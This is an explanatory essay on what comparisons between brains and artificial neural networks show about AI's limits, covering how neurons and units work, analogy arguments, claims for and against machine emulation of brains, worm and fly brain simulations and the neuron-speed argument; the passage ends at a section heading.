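# What comparisons between brains and neural networks can show about the limits of AI

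## What an argument from brains to machines claims

People have compared artificial neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, with the human brain since the first networks were built. Many forecasts about AI rely on this comparison. Some forecasters hold that a machine built like a brain can do whatever a person does. Others estimate how much computation the brain performs to predict when AI will reach human level. Sceptics expect progress in neural networks to stall because the networks differ from brains.

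Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a short version of the hopeful argument in a speech at the University of Toronto on 6 June 2025. He told the graduates that AI will one day do all the things that people can do, "not just some of them, but all of them", because "the brain is a biological computer" and a digital computer should be able to do the same. Shimabukuro (2025) transcribed the main passages, in which Sutskever calls this the one-sentence summary of his case. He also offered a timescale of three, five or maybe ten years, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life*, and called the AI of the day "so deficient". The implications of such a comparison depend on what brains and networks are, and on which conclusion the speaker wants to draw.

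### Neurons and units

The human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, cells that signal to one another across some 100 trillion connections called synapses, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK*. A neuron receives signals through branching arms called dendrites and sends them down a long fibre called the axon. At a synapse, the sending cell usually releases molecules that make the receiving cell more or less likely to fire. If the receiving cell is stimulated strongly enough, it fires a spike, a burst of electricity that runs along its axon and triggers the release of molecules at the next synapses. Spikes are all-or-nothing, but their rate can convey an amount. For example, maggots have a neuron that fires more the further the body stretches.

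An artificial neuron, or unit, keeps the outline of this and drops the chemistry. It is a small function:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The inputs x₁ to xₙ are numbers, either raw data such as the brightness of pixels or the outputs of other units. Each weight w sets how much its input counts. A negative weight makes a positive input lower the total, much as an inhibitory synapse reduces a neuron's activity. The bias b shifts the total up or down. The function f is a fixed curve, and one common choice leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With inputs of 1 and 2, weights of 0.5 and −1 and a bias of 2, the total is 0.5 − 2 + 2 = 0.5, so the output is also 0.5.

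The data scientist George Čevora (2019) writes in *The relationship between Biological and Artificial Intelligence* that biological and artificial neurons both combine signals from several others, transform the result with a non-linear function and pass it on. On this reading, an artificial neuron's output corresponds to a rate of spiking, not a single spike.

A network arranges units in layers, so that the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Without the bend in f, any stack of layers would reduce to one weighted sum, and adding layers would gain nothing. The network's parameters are its weights and biases, and current language models have billions of them.

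### Training and its cost

A computer sets the network's parameters through training. It runs examples through the network, measures the error in each output and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. Backpropagation computes how much each weight contributed to the error by applying the chain rule of calculus, starting at the output and working backwards.

Suppose the right answer in the example above was 1 and the error is E = ½(y − 1)², which comes to 0.125. A small rise in y lowers E at a rate of 0.5. Each weight affects y in proportion to its input, so raising the weights lowers E at rates of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and 0.5 × 2 = 1, and raising the bias lowers it at a rate of 0.5. If we raise each parameter by a tenth of its rate, the weights become 0.55 and −0.9, the bias becomes 2.05, the output rises to 0.8 and the error falls to 0.02. In a deep network, the calculation continues backward through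 the connecting weights, layer by layer, until every parameter has its correction.

The unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a pair of numbers. The unit above needs two multiplications and two additions, and a network that uses each weight once generally needs roughly two FLOP per weight. FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second, measures a computer's speed. Training compute is the total number of operations used to produce a network, and running compute is the number the network uses each time it runs. Training takes far more operations than any single use because it repeats the forward and backward calculations over a huge number of examples.

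### A shared ancestry

Units resemble neurons because they began as a theory of neurons. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the nerve cell as a logic device that is either on or off, and argued that networks of such cells could perform simple calculations with true and false statements. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb added that pathways in the brain grow stronger with use. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a machine along these lines unveiled in 1958, gave each connection a weight and changed the weights depending on whether its predictions were right.

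The perceptron had no layers between input and output. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that such a network cannot even compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They also wrongly guessed that all neural networks would have this limitation, and Čevora blames this guess for halting research for almost two decades.

Neuroscience contributed again when David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that the visual system of cats passes signals through layers of neurons that respond to increasingly complex details. Convolutional networks, which recognise objects in images, follow a simplified version of that scheme. Backpropagation, which made networks with several layers trainable, did not come directly from neuroscience. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues published the influential paper on it in 1986. Deeper networks became practical only once hardware could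 run many calculations at once. In 2012 Sutskever, Hinton and Alex Krizhevsky built AlexNet, a convolutional network that identified objects far more accurately than competing methods, according to the University of Toronto's *Ilya Sutskever, a leader in AI and its responsible development*. Today's language models still consist of weighted sums and fixed curves, and developers still train them with backpropagation.

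This history is weak evidence that brains and networks work alike, because engineers built in much of the likeness on purpose. They also copied a model of the neuron that the historian of science Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine was "complete rubbish" as an account of real nervous systems.

### Five conclusions

Sutskever's remark about the biological computer and his range of years are separate claims, and a listener could accept one and reject the other. Arguments from the brain aim at five conclusions that speakers often run together:

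1. Some machine could match a human brain.
2. Networks of today's kind could match it.
3. A stated amount of computing and data is enough.
4. It will happen by a given date.
5. Human ability is, or is not, a ceiling for machines.

Flight shows how different these points are. In 1903 anyone who had watched a bird had conclusive evidence that heavier-than-air flight is possible, but very little evidence on the other four points. Birds did not show which design would work. Smithsonian Magazine (2020) suggests that watching them may even have stalled progress, because bird flight is neither the simplest nor the most efficient way to fly. The engineer Otto Lilienthal and other glider builders did copy the fixed, curved wing of soaring birds, but nobody could control larger aircraft effectively before the Wright brothers. A machine with different wings and a passenger would also need a different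 amount of power than a bird uses.

The comparison between birds and flying machines was most misleading about when machines would fly. In October 1903, a *New York Times* editorial reasoned from the time evolution might take to give a bird working wings, and concluded that a flying machine could be one to ten million years away. The Wrights flew nine weeks later, as Pessimists Archive's *When the Wright Brothers Proved the NYtimes Wrong* points out. Some AI forecasters use a loosely similar method when they base estimates on "biological anchors" taken from the brain. Aircraft now fly faster and higher than any bird, so the abilities of birds did not set a limit for machines either.

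### When a likeness counts as evidence

An argument from analogy concludes that a target has some feature because it resembles a source that has that feature. In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), the philosopher Mary Hesse set out such arguments in two columns. She uses her simplest table to test the idea that people live on the moon, and Bartha (2015) reproduces the table in *Analogy in the natural sciences*.

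| Earth | Moon |
|---|---|
| is round | is round |
| has air | has no air |
| has human inhabitants | unknown |

Reading across shows how the two bodies are alike and different, while reading down shows how the features of one body are related, usually causally. Hesse required observable likenesses, a causal connection between the shared features and the inferred one, and no known essential difference. The inference that the moon has humans meets only the first requirement, because the moon's roundness does nothing to produce humans and it has none of the air they need.

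Her conditions turned out to be too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, and predicted in 1749 that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between those properties and attraction to pointed rods, but his argument was still reasonable, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) observes. Paul Bartha, who wrote the article, had already proposed two looser conditions in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010). "Prior association" requires a clear connection, within the source, between the known similarities and the feature that the argument carries over to the target. The connection may be causal, but a proof, a shared function or a strong correlation will also do. "Potential for generalization" requires some reason to think that the same connection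 could hold in the target, which means that no critical difference between source and target rules it out.

Neither condition involves counting similarities. The relation "has the same colour as" between swans obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with" between line segments, but nobody should infer that congruent lines gather in groups because swans of one colour do. Hesse herself gave some weight to overall resemblance. In a passage quoted in Norton's *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021), she remarks that Venus would give better grounds than the moon for inferring human inhabitants because it is more like the Earth. But the surface of Venus is hot enough to melt lead, so people could not live there despite the resemblance.

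The argument for life on Mars is a fuller example of how these tests work. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might well be inhabited, because they orbit the sun, receive its light and turn on an axis as the Earth does, and several have moons. To apply Bartha's first condition, we ask what life on Earth depends on. Sunlight is a plausible answer, but air and liquid water, which Reid's list omits, are better ones. Mars has hardly any of either today, which badly weakens the case for present life. It had both several billion years ago, so the case for ancient life survives.

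The cold of Mars makes life there less likely but does not rule it out, since organisms live within Antarctic ice and rock, as Easwaran notes in a review of *By Parallel Reasoning*. Present-day Mars resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer ancient Mars did, yet it is less likely to support life. Earth and Mars both have moons, but if life began in tide pools, this similarity is misleading because the moons of Mars are too small to raise tides.

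An argument that passes these tests supports only a modest conclusion. Easwaran explains Bartha's reasoning with the example of someone buying a used car. If one car is still a live option, and a second car shares some of the features the buyer cares about and is not known to differ in any of them, then the second car must be a live option too. The buyer therefore has a reason to look at the second car, but little reason yet to buy it.

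Norton doubts that any general test can separate good analogies from bad. Physicists once inferred that heat was a conserved substance because it flows from hot to cold much as a fluid flows, and that light needed a medium because sound and water waves do. Both arguments appealed to causal connections and looked strong, and only later discoveries in physics overturned them. Norton thinks the support for an analogy comes from particular facts about the two things compared, and Bartha (2020) agrees that no universal formal scheme exists. The tests still help identify which facts an argument needs.

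A likeness between brains and networks supports a conclusion about AI only if it bears on whatever produces the ability in question. Čevora gives a reason for caution about likening single neurons to artificial units. Enough artificial units can approximate any function, but so can polynomials, and nobody thinks polynomials resemble brain cells. Someone who relies on a likeness must also show that the known differences do not matter to the conclusion. A sceptic who argues from a difference must show that the missing feature is needed for the ability and that nothing else could serve the same function.

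Whether a difference between brains and machines matters depends on the conclusion being drawn. The brain runs on about 20 watts, far less than the computers that train and run large networks. That gap is irrelevant to whether some machine could match a person, but it matters for how much such a machine would cost to run, and therefore how soon anyone is likely to build it.

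## Whether a computer can in principle do what a brain does

The most modest of the five conclusions is that some machine could match a human brain, and most of the others depend on it. Its supporters usually offer an existence-proof argument, which holds that human-level intelligence must be possible in a machine because a physical system, the brain, already has it. The argument has three premises.

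1. The brain is a physical system, and its physical workings produce human intelligence.
2. A computation can reproduce, closely enough, whatever in those workings matters for intelligence.
3. A digital computer with enough memory and time can run any such computation.

If all three premises hold, a digital computer running the right program could do what a brain does. Sutskever's phrase "biological computer" combines the first two premises, but someone could accept that the brain is physical and deny that it computes.

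The philosopher David Chalmers gave a more careful version in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). In his emulation argument, he reasoned that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate this machine within centuries, and that an emulation of it would amount to AI. He concluded that there will be AI within centuries unless something such as a disaster or a deliberate ban prevents it. He used "emulation" to mean a simulation of the brain's internal processes detailed enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. The existence-proof argument requires only that such an emulation be possible, even if no one ever builds one.

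### What the premises rest on

Few scientists dispute the first premise. Strokes, anaesthetics and electrical stimulation change how people think, and physiologists have found no event in the brain that lacks a physical cause. Someone who believes in a non-physical mind can still reject the premise, and the rest of the argument will then not persuade them.

The third premise comes from Alan Turing. A Turing machine is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape according to a fixed table of rules. Turing proved in 1936 that a single "universal" machine can imitate any other Turing machine whose rules are written on its tape. An ordinary computer is a universal machine with limited memory, which is why the same laptop can run a chess program and a weather model.

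The Church-Turing thesis does not establish the second premise, although people often also cite it as support. The thesis, named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, holds that a Turing machine can work out anything a person can work out by following explicit rules with pencil and paper. It does not cover whether brains follow rules, or whether every physical process has a computable description. A claim about all physical processes requires a much stronger principle, such as the one the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985, that a universal computing machine could simulate any finite physical system. Known physics seems to fit Deutsch's principle, but nobody has proved it.

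A computer can only approximate the voltages in a neuron, because they vary continuously and a computer stores numbers to a limited number of digits. But neurons are noisy. A spike that arrives at a synapse often fails to release any signalling molecules, so a brain that works reliably cannot depend on the fifteenth decimal place of a voltage. A simulation whose errors are smaller than this noise should behave like a brain, though it would not reproduce exactly what a particular brain does at a particular time.

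Some philosophers reply that a simulated brain would not think, just as a simulated storm would not make anyone wet. This may be a good objection to claims about machine consciousness, but the conclusion here is about what a machine can do, and a simulation of someone adding two numbers does produce their sum.

### Quantum brains

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose disputed the second premise in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He started from Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that, for any consistent set of formal rules that covers basic arithmetic, there is a true statement that the rules cannot prove. Penrose argued that human mathematicians can see that this statement is true, so their understanding does not come from any such set of rules. He concluded that no computer program could match their understanding, because a program is a set of rules.

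Most logicians reject the step that says mathematicians can see that Gödel's statement is true. Mathematicians can prove that it is true if the rules are consistent, but so can a computer. To conclude that the statement is true, a mathematician has to know that the rules are consistent. Nobody knows this about the rules, if any, that govern their own brain, and mathematicians do make mistakes.

Penrose also needed a physical process that no computer could simulate. A conventional computer can simulate ordinary quantum systems, however slowly, so he proposed that gravity makes quantum states collapse in a way that no algorithm can reproduce. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that these collapses occur in microtubules, protein tubes that help give cells their shape.

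The usual objection is that the brain is too warm and wet for the relevant quantum states to last. Max Tegmark calculated in *Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (2000) that contact with the surroundings would destroy them within about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Neurons work on scales of a thousandth of a second or longer, which is at least ten billion times as long. Hameroff and two colleagues recalculated with different assumptions in 2002 and got 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, which is still too short unless some further mechanism protects the states. There is newer evidence that microtubules play some part in anaesthesia. In an experiment by Khan and colleagues (2024), rats given a drug that stabilises microtubules took about a minute longer to pass out under an anaesthetic gas. But this does not show that the microtubules were doing anything quantum, let alone anything a computer could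 not simulate.

Even if Penrose is right, his theory would rule out only digital computers. Chalmers points out that if the brain uses some special physical process, engineers could in principle build a machine that uses it too.

### Systems too complex to model

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith deny the second premise for a different reason. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they argue that mathematics cannot adequately model certain complex systems, including the human mind and brain. Nobody can solve these systems' equations exactly, and approximations fail because small errors grow. If an error of one part in a million doubles every second, it is about as large as the quantity itself after twenty seconds.

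Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, reconstructs two arguments from their work. The first concerns how people cope with the world:

1. Some complex systems have no adequate computational model.
2. People cope with the world.
3. If brains are computers, people can cope only by computing adequate models of some of these systems.
4. Therefore brains are not computers.

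Landgrebe and Smith hold that people cope by "coupling" with their surroundings, adjusting to them continuously through the body, rather than by computing. The second argument applies the first premise to the brain: if the brain is one of these complex systems, no computer can emulate it. Simon rejects both arguments and defends the view that human intelligence is computational.

The third premise of the coping argument looks weak. A fielder can catch a high ball without a model of the wind. Experiments suggest that fielders run so that the ball keeps rising at a steady rate in their view, which brings them to where they can catch it. This is the kind of coupling Landgrebe and Smith describe, but a computer with a camera and legs could follow the same simple rule.

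In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), William Rapaport concentrates on the emulation argument. He argues that Landgrebe and Smith show at most that present mathematics cannot produce perfect models, which leaves open both new mathematics and imperfect models. He adds that perfection may be unnecessary or even unhelpful. Weather models, for example, cannot predict the weather on a given day next year, because small errors in today's measurements grow too large, but they still produce realistic storms and seasons. An emulation of a brain would likewise diverge from the original brain, but two people also diverge from each other, and so would one person who lived the same day twice with slightly different noise in the brain. To show that machines cannot be intelligent, Landgrebe and Smith would need to show that small errors make an emulation unintelligent, as well as making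 it diverge from the original.

### Depending on the medium

A digital computer keeps software separate from hardware, so the same program gives the same result on any suitable chip. Engineers ensure this by forcing every transistor to be clearly on or clearly off, which uses a lot of energy. Brains don't separate software from hardware. In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), Geoffrey Hinton discusses analog hardware that doesn't either. If voltages represent the activities of units and electrical conductances represent the weights, the charge that flows per unit time is the product of the two, and the charges add together. A digital chip must switch many transistors to multiply the same two numbers.

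Hinton uses the term "mortal computation" for computation that depends on the quirks of a particular piece of hardware. A network that learns to use those quirks cannot be moved to another piece, so what it has learned is lost when that hardware fails. In *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism* (2022), the philosopher Paul Thagard argues more broadly that real information processing needs energy, so we cannot treat minds as abstract programs that could run equally well on anything.

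This is a good argument against the idea that the medium never matters. A brain simulated on the wrong hardware might run a thousand times too slowly to hold a conversation, or use the output of a power station. But the third premise assumes the computer has as much memory and time as it needs, so speed and energy use bear only on whether a stated amount of computing is enough, which depends on estimates of how many operations per second the brain performs. Separating software from hardware also lets thousands of identical copies of a network learn from different data and then combine their changes, an advantage that brains lack.

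### Copying real nervous systems

If the second premise is true, a computer should be able to copy at least a simple nervous system. The obvious candidate is that of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. John White and colleagues published a nearly complete map of its wiring in 1986. Forty years later, no simulation reproduces the worm's whole range of behaviour.

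The main obstacle is that a wiring diagram leaves out much of what determines how signals travel. It shows which cells touch, but not reliably how strong each connection is or whether it excites or inhibits, and it omits the chemical signals that cells release into the surrounding fluid. In *Neural Signal Propagation Atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how other neurons responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The responses often differed from what the anatomy predicted, partly because some neurons signalled to each other without a synapse between them.

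Later models therefore combine the map with other data. In 2024 Mengdi Zhao and colleagues published a simulation that joins 136 detailed model neurons to a soft virtual body in a simulated fluid. The virtual worm moves towards food in a zigzag, as real worms do. To produce this behaviour, the researchers had to adjust the connection strengths until the network's activity resembled recordings from live animals.

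The fruit fly is a much larger test. In October 2024 the FlyWire project published the wiring of an adult fly's whole brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned this map into a working model in *A Drosophila Computational Brain Model Reveals Sensorimotor Processing* (2024). They gave every neuron the same simple rule for when to fire, and had it excite or inhibit other neurons depending on which chemical it was predicted to release. When they switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that make a fly extend its mouthparts to feed. Most of the model's predictions they checked in live flies were right.

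Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) found a way to fill in some of what the map omits. They built a network with the wiring of the fly's visual system and trained it to detect motion, letting the training set the unknown properties of the cells and synapses. The simulated cells then responded much as real ones had in experiments. The map alone was not enough to determine how the cells would respond, but the map and the task together predicted much of their behaviour.

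Newer simulations have added a virtual body or covered more neurons. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected Shiu's brain model to a virtual fly that walks, grooms and feeds. A few of the model's neurons selected and steered the movements, but separate software produced the detailed leg motion, so it is hard to tell how much of the behaviour comes from the copied brain. In November 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese collaborators announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Nobody has mapped the wiring of an entire mouse cortex, so the team filled it in from statistics about cell types and connections. The result resembles mouse cortex in general but contains nothing that any particular mouse had learned.

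None of this work has revealed a process in a neuron that a computer could not simulate, and the successes with flies are modest evidence for the second premise. They also show how little anyone yet knows about which details matter. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's, so emulating a fly's brain is very little help in predicting when AI will match people. The developers of today's AI instead train networks on data, so a suitable program must exist and training must also find it.

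### A proof that learning is intractable

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that cognition may be a form of computation and deny that anyone can recreate it by learning from data. They claim a mathematical proof.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants a program that behaves like a person. Ingenia can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D, each consisting of a situation s and something a human might do in it, b. A string of n binary digits describes each situation. The data contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented. Her program A may be no longer than some limit K. For each situation there is a set B_s of acceptable human behaviours among all possible behaviours B, and the program succeeds if

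Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The first term on the right is the success rate of a random guess. The second, ε(n), is a margin that may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Suppose there are eight possible behaviours, two of them acceptable, and the margin is 1/n². With situations of 100 digits, a random guess succeeds 25% of the time, and Ingenia's program has to succeed only 25.01% of the time. She needs to find such a program only with non-negligible probability.

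According to the theorem, even this task is intractable, meaning that no method can do it in a time that grows only as a fixed power of n. Like most such results, it relies on the standard assumption that the problems known as NP-hard have no fast solution. If the number of steps doubled with every extra digit, a situation of ten digits would take about a thousand steps and one of a hundred digits about 10³⁰.

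The proof works by contradiction. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable. The solver receives binary strings, each labelled 0 or 1, and a promise that either some short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin flip. The solver has to determine which is true.

Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. We could give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", let it produce a program, and test that program on fresh examples, repeating this enough times to make bad luck unlikely. The method would eventually produce a program that clearly beats a coin flip if and only if a perfect program exists. It would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result.

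van Rooij and colleagues infer that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that looks human only in undemanding tests. They extend the conclusion to separate abilities such as language and perception. And because they gave Ingenia perfect data and a very low bar, they regard the theorem as a lower bound on how hard the real task is.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, traces the error to a change in the meaning of D. D starts as the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution the puzzle supplies, provided a computer can sample from it efficiently. A method that learns human behaviour could therefore fail on the puzzle's strings without contradiction. The proof establishes only that no method learns quickly from *every* such distribution, and computer scientists have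 known results of that kind since the 1980s.

To show that the proof is flawed, Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" in it with "the labels in ImageNet", the collection of photographs on which AlexNet succeeded in 2012. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also imply that learning to label those photographs is intractable. It would imply the same about learning to tell bright images from dark ones, which is trivial.

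Human behaviour has a lot of structure that the puzzle's strings may lack. People who play chess mostly make legal moves, and people who write mostly produce grammatical sentences. A learner can exploit such structure if it has suitable inductive biases, which are built-in tendencies to prefer some patterns over others. Convolutional networks learned to recognise photographs partly because their design suits images.

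A defender of the theorem might look for intractable cases in human behaviour, since people can carry out algorithms, including ones that scramble a message so thoroughly that nobody could learn the rule from the results. But Guerzhoy notes that people have little working memory and usually carry out such algorithms on paper. If the data include the intermediate steps, the rule may be easy to learn. Removing those steps makes the problem hard, but it is then no longer a natural problem.

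The claim of a lower bound fails for the same reason. Perfect data make Ingenia's task easier than the real one, but requiring her method to handle any distribution may make it far harder. Children come to behave like the people around them after a few years of imperfect examples, so at least one kind of learner has the right biases. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that AI can learn human behaviour, and agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved human-level AI inevitable. Success depends on whether engineers find biases that suit the data, and complexity theory has not settled that.

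### Are brains general?

A public argument in December 2025 was about much the same issue. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. His example was chess, at which humans "suck" because they cannot hold enough sequences of moves in memory. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

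Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it learns. But he wrote that a general system's architecture can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that both the human brain and AI foundation models are "approximate Turing Machines". He found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, science and the Boeing 747.

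LeCun and three co-authors answered in February 2026 with *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They doubt that brains are approximately Turing-complete, meaning able to run any program if given enough memory and time. Even if brains are, they argue, a brain with finite memory, time and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. In their view, people feel that their intelligence is general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best human chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards.

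Most yes-or-no questions about strings of just fifty binary digits have too many answers for a brain to store. There are 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits, and a question can have either answer for each string, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible sets of answers. For n = 50, recording an arbitrary set takes 2⁵⁰ bits, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stored five bits, a brain would hold 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, less than half of what it needs.

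But nearly all of these are patternless lists that nobody has a reason to learn, and the same arithmetic applies to any computer of similar size. It shows that no finite system is universal, which Hassabis had already conceded, but not that brains are narrow on problems with some structure. The two sides mostly disagree about which range of problems should count as "general".

A more serious weakness in Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines is that a Turing-complete system can run any program but can't necessarily learn it. Conway's Game of Life, in which squares on a grid turn on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on, is Turing-complete on an unlimited grid but does not learn. Even if brains and AI models are both Turing-complete, so are many systems that show no intelligence. A brain or a network with fixed memory is also strictly less powerful than a Turing machine, though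 a notebook or an external file helps make up the difference.

Hassabis separated the theoretical point from claims about existing systems. In January 2026 he told an audience at Davos that those systems were "nowhere near" human-level general intelligence, Fortune (2026) reported, although later that year he said humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity", according to The Decoder. LeCun's doubts about language models have less to do with computability than with what a system can learn from text.

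### From existence to training

Optimists sometimes try to get from "some program exists" to "a neural network can learn it" by way of the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and, independently, Kurt Hornik and colleagues proved in 1989. Take any continuous function f whose inputs each lie between 0 and 1, and any margin of error ε, however small. Then there is a network with one layer of N units between input and output such that

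|f(x) − (a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_Nσ(w_N·x + b_N))| < ε

for every input x. Here σ is the fixed curve of the units, w and b are their weights and biases, and the numbers a are the weights of the output. If the relation between what a person perceives and does were a function of this kind, some network would match it as closely as we like.

The theorem does not limit N. A simple way to build such a network is to combine a few units into a "bump" that is high in one small region and zero elsewhere, then cover the range of inputs with bumps of the right heights. Ten bumps might be enough for a function of one input. At the same resolution, two inputs need 100 bumps, and an image of only 100 pixels needs 10¹⁰⁰, which is more than the atoms in the observable universe. Functions with more structure often need far fewer units, but the theorem does not show which ones do.

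It also gives no method for finding the weights. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah demonstrate the difficulty in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017). They chose a hidden subset of positions in a string of binary digits and trained a network to determine whether the number of ones in those positions was odd. A small network can compute this exactly, but training by small corrections, the method described in the previous section, made no progress once the strings had about 30 digits. The corrections are almost the same whichever positions are chosen, so they barely indicate which ones matter. A different method, which treats each example as an equation and solves the equations together, easily finds the subset from a few dozen examples.

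The third gap concerns data. Infinitely many functions fit any finite set of examples, and they can differ on other inputs. Whether training produces one that also works in new situations depends on the network's inductive biases and on the data, which theorems about what networks can represent do not cover.

van Rooij and colleagues quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor on this sort of inference: "possible in principle bakes no bread". Sutskever himself seems to keep the two questions apart. Months before his speech in Toronto, he had indicated that the established recipe for scaling up AI had reached its limits and that the field needed new approaches, as The Decoder noted. The brain is good evidence that a suitable program exists. Whether training can find one has to be learned from the networks themselves, and from how closely their circumstances resemble those in which brains learn.

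## The argument from the speed of neurons

Even if a suitable program exists, it might need a network too large for anyone to build. An argument from the speed of neurons tries to close part of this gap. It aims at the second of the five conclusions, that networks of today's kind could match a brain, and covers only what people do very quickly. It has three premises:

1. A neuron takes about 10 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) to respond to its inputs and pass on a signal.
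2. People can recognise an object in about 100 milliseconds.
3. An artificial unit can do roughly what a neuron does in one such step.

A neuron cannot react to a signal before the signal arrives, so recognising an object takes a chain of steps, each of which depends on the one before. If recognition takes 100 milliseconds and each step takes 10, the chain can have at most 10 steps. Billions of neurons can work in parallel within a step, but they cannot make the chain any longer. The layers of an artificial network also run in sequence, so a network with ten layers and enough units in each should be able to recognise the object, and to do anything else a person does in a tenth of a second.

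### From a hundred steps to ten

The computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard proposed an earlier version of this argument, the hundred-step rule, in 1982. *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks* (Feldman, Fanty and colleagues, 1987) gives the arithmetic. People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. Neurons take a few milliseconds per step, so at 5 milliseconds each, half a second allows about 100 steps. The best AI programs of the time needed millions of steps for such tasks and were much less general.

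A conventional computer keeps its data in a passive memory, and a processor works through them one after another. In *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, Feldman (1986) used the hundred-step rule to argue that a brain organised this way would be too slow by many orders of magnitude, so the brain must do most of its work in parallel. The rule limits the number of steps in the brain, but it does not imply that an artificial network with a hundred steps could do the same work.

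Simon Thorpe, Denis Fize and Catherine Marlot timed recognition more directly in *Speed of processing in the human visual system* (1996). They showed volunteers new photographs for 20 milliseconds each and asked them to respond only if a photograph contained an animal. Because reaction times include the time taken to move a hand, the researchers also recorded electrical activity from the scalp. About 150 milliseconds after a picture appeared, activity over the front of the head became more negative if there was no animal in it, so the brain had begun to tell the two kinds of picture apart by then. At 10 milliseconds per step, this allows 15 steps, some of which take place in the eye.

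Practice does not seem to shorten the chain of processing steps. In *A limit to the speed of processing in ultra-rapid visual categorization*, Fabre-Thorpe, Delorme and colleagues (2001) trained people on a set of photographs for three weeks, and they still spotted animals in new scenes as fast as in the familiar ones. But spotting an animal is a coarse judgement, and people need longer to see that the animal is a dog.

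At the NeurIPS conference in December 2014, Sutskever argued from this limit on the brain that a large network with ten layers could do anything a person can do in a fraction of a second. In a 2020 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever*, he explained that neurons fire perhaps ten times in 100 milliseconds, which is "kind of like 10 layers". The number also had a practical origin. In 2010, James Martens managed to train a ten-layer network from scratch, which convinced Sutskever that deep networks were powerful.

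Sutskever returned to the argument at the same conference in December 2024. If even one person can do a task in a fraction of a second, he said, then a ten-layer network can do it too, because we could copy that person's connections into the network. This argument assumes that artificial units are good substitutes for neurons, which Feldman's rule did not assume. Sutskever had admitted in the 2020 interview that this was a guess. He had thought an artificial neuron was probably not so different from a real one, "so let's just assume it is and roll with it".

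Andrew Ng, who then led AI research at the Chinese company Baidu, published a practical counterpart in *Harvard Business Review* in November 2016. He wrote that AI can probably take over any mental task that an ordinary person finishes in under a second, either already or in the near future. A second allows 100 steps of 10 milliseconds, but Ng based his rule on what trained networks could already do, not on the speed of neurons. He added that developers need a great many examples of inputs paired with the right responses. You can often tell within a second that an old friend is upset, but you learned to do so over years that nobody recorded as data. The rule also covers only mental tasks, so it does not cover returning a fast tennis serve, which professionals manage within a few hundred milliseconds, according to Nautilus' *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient?*

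### How long a step takes

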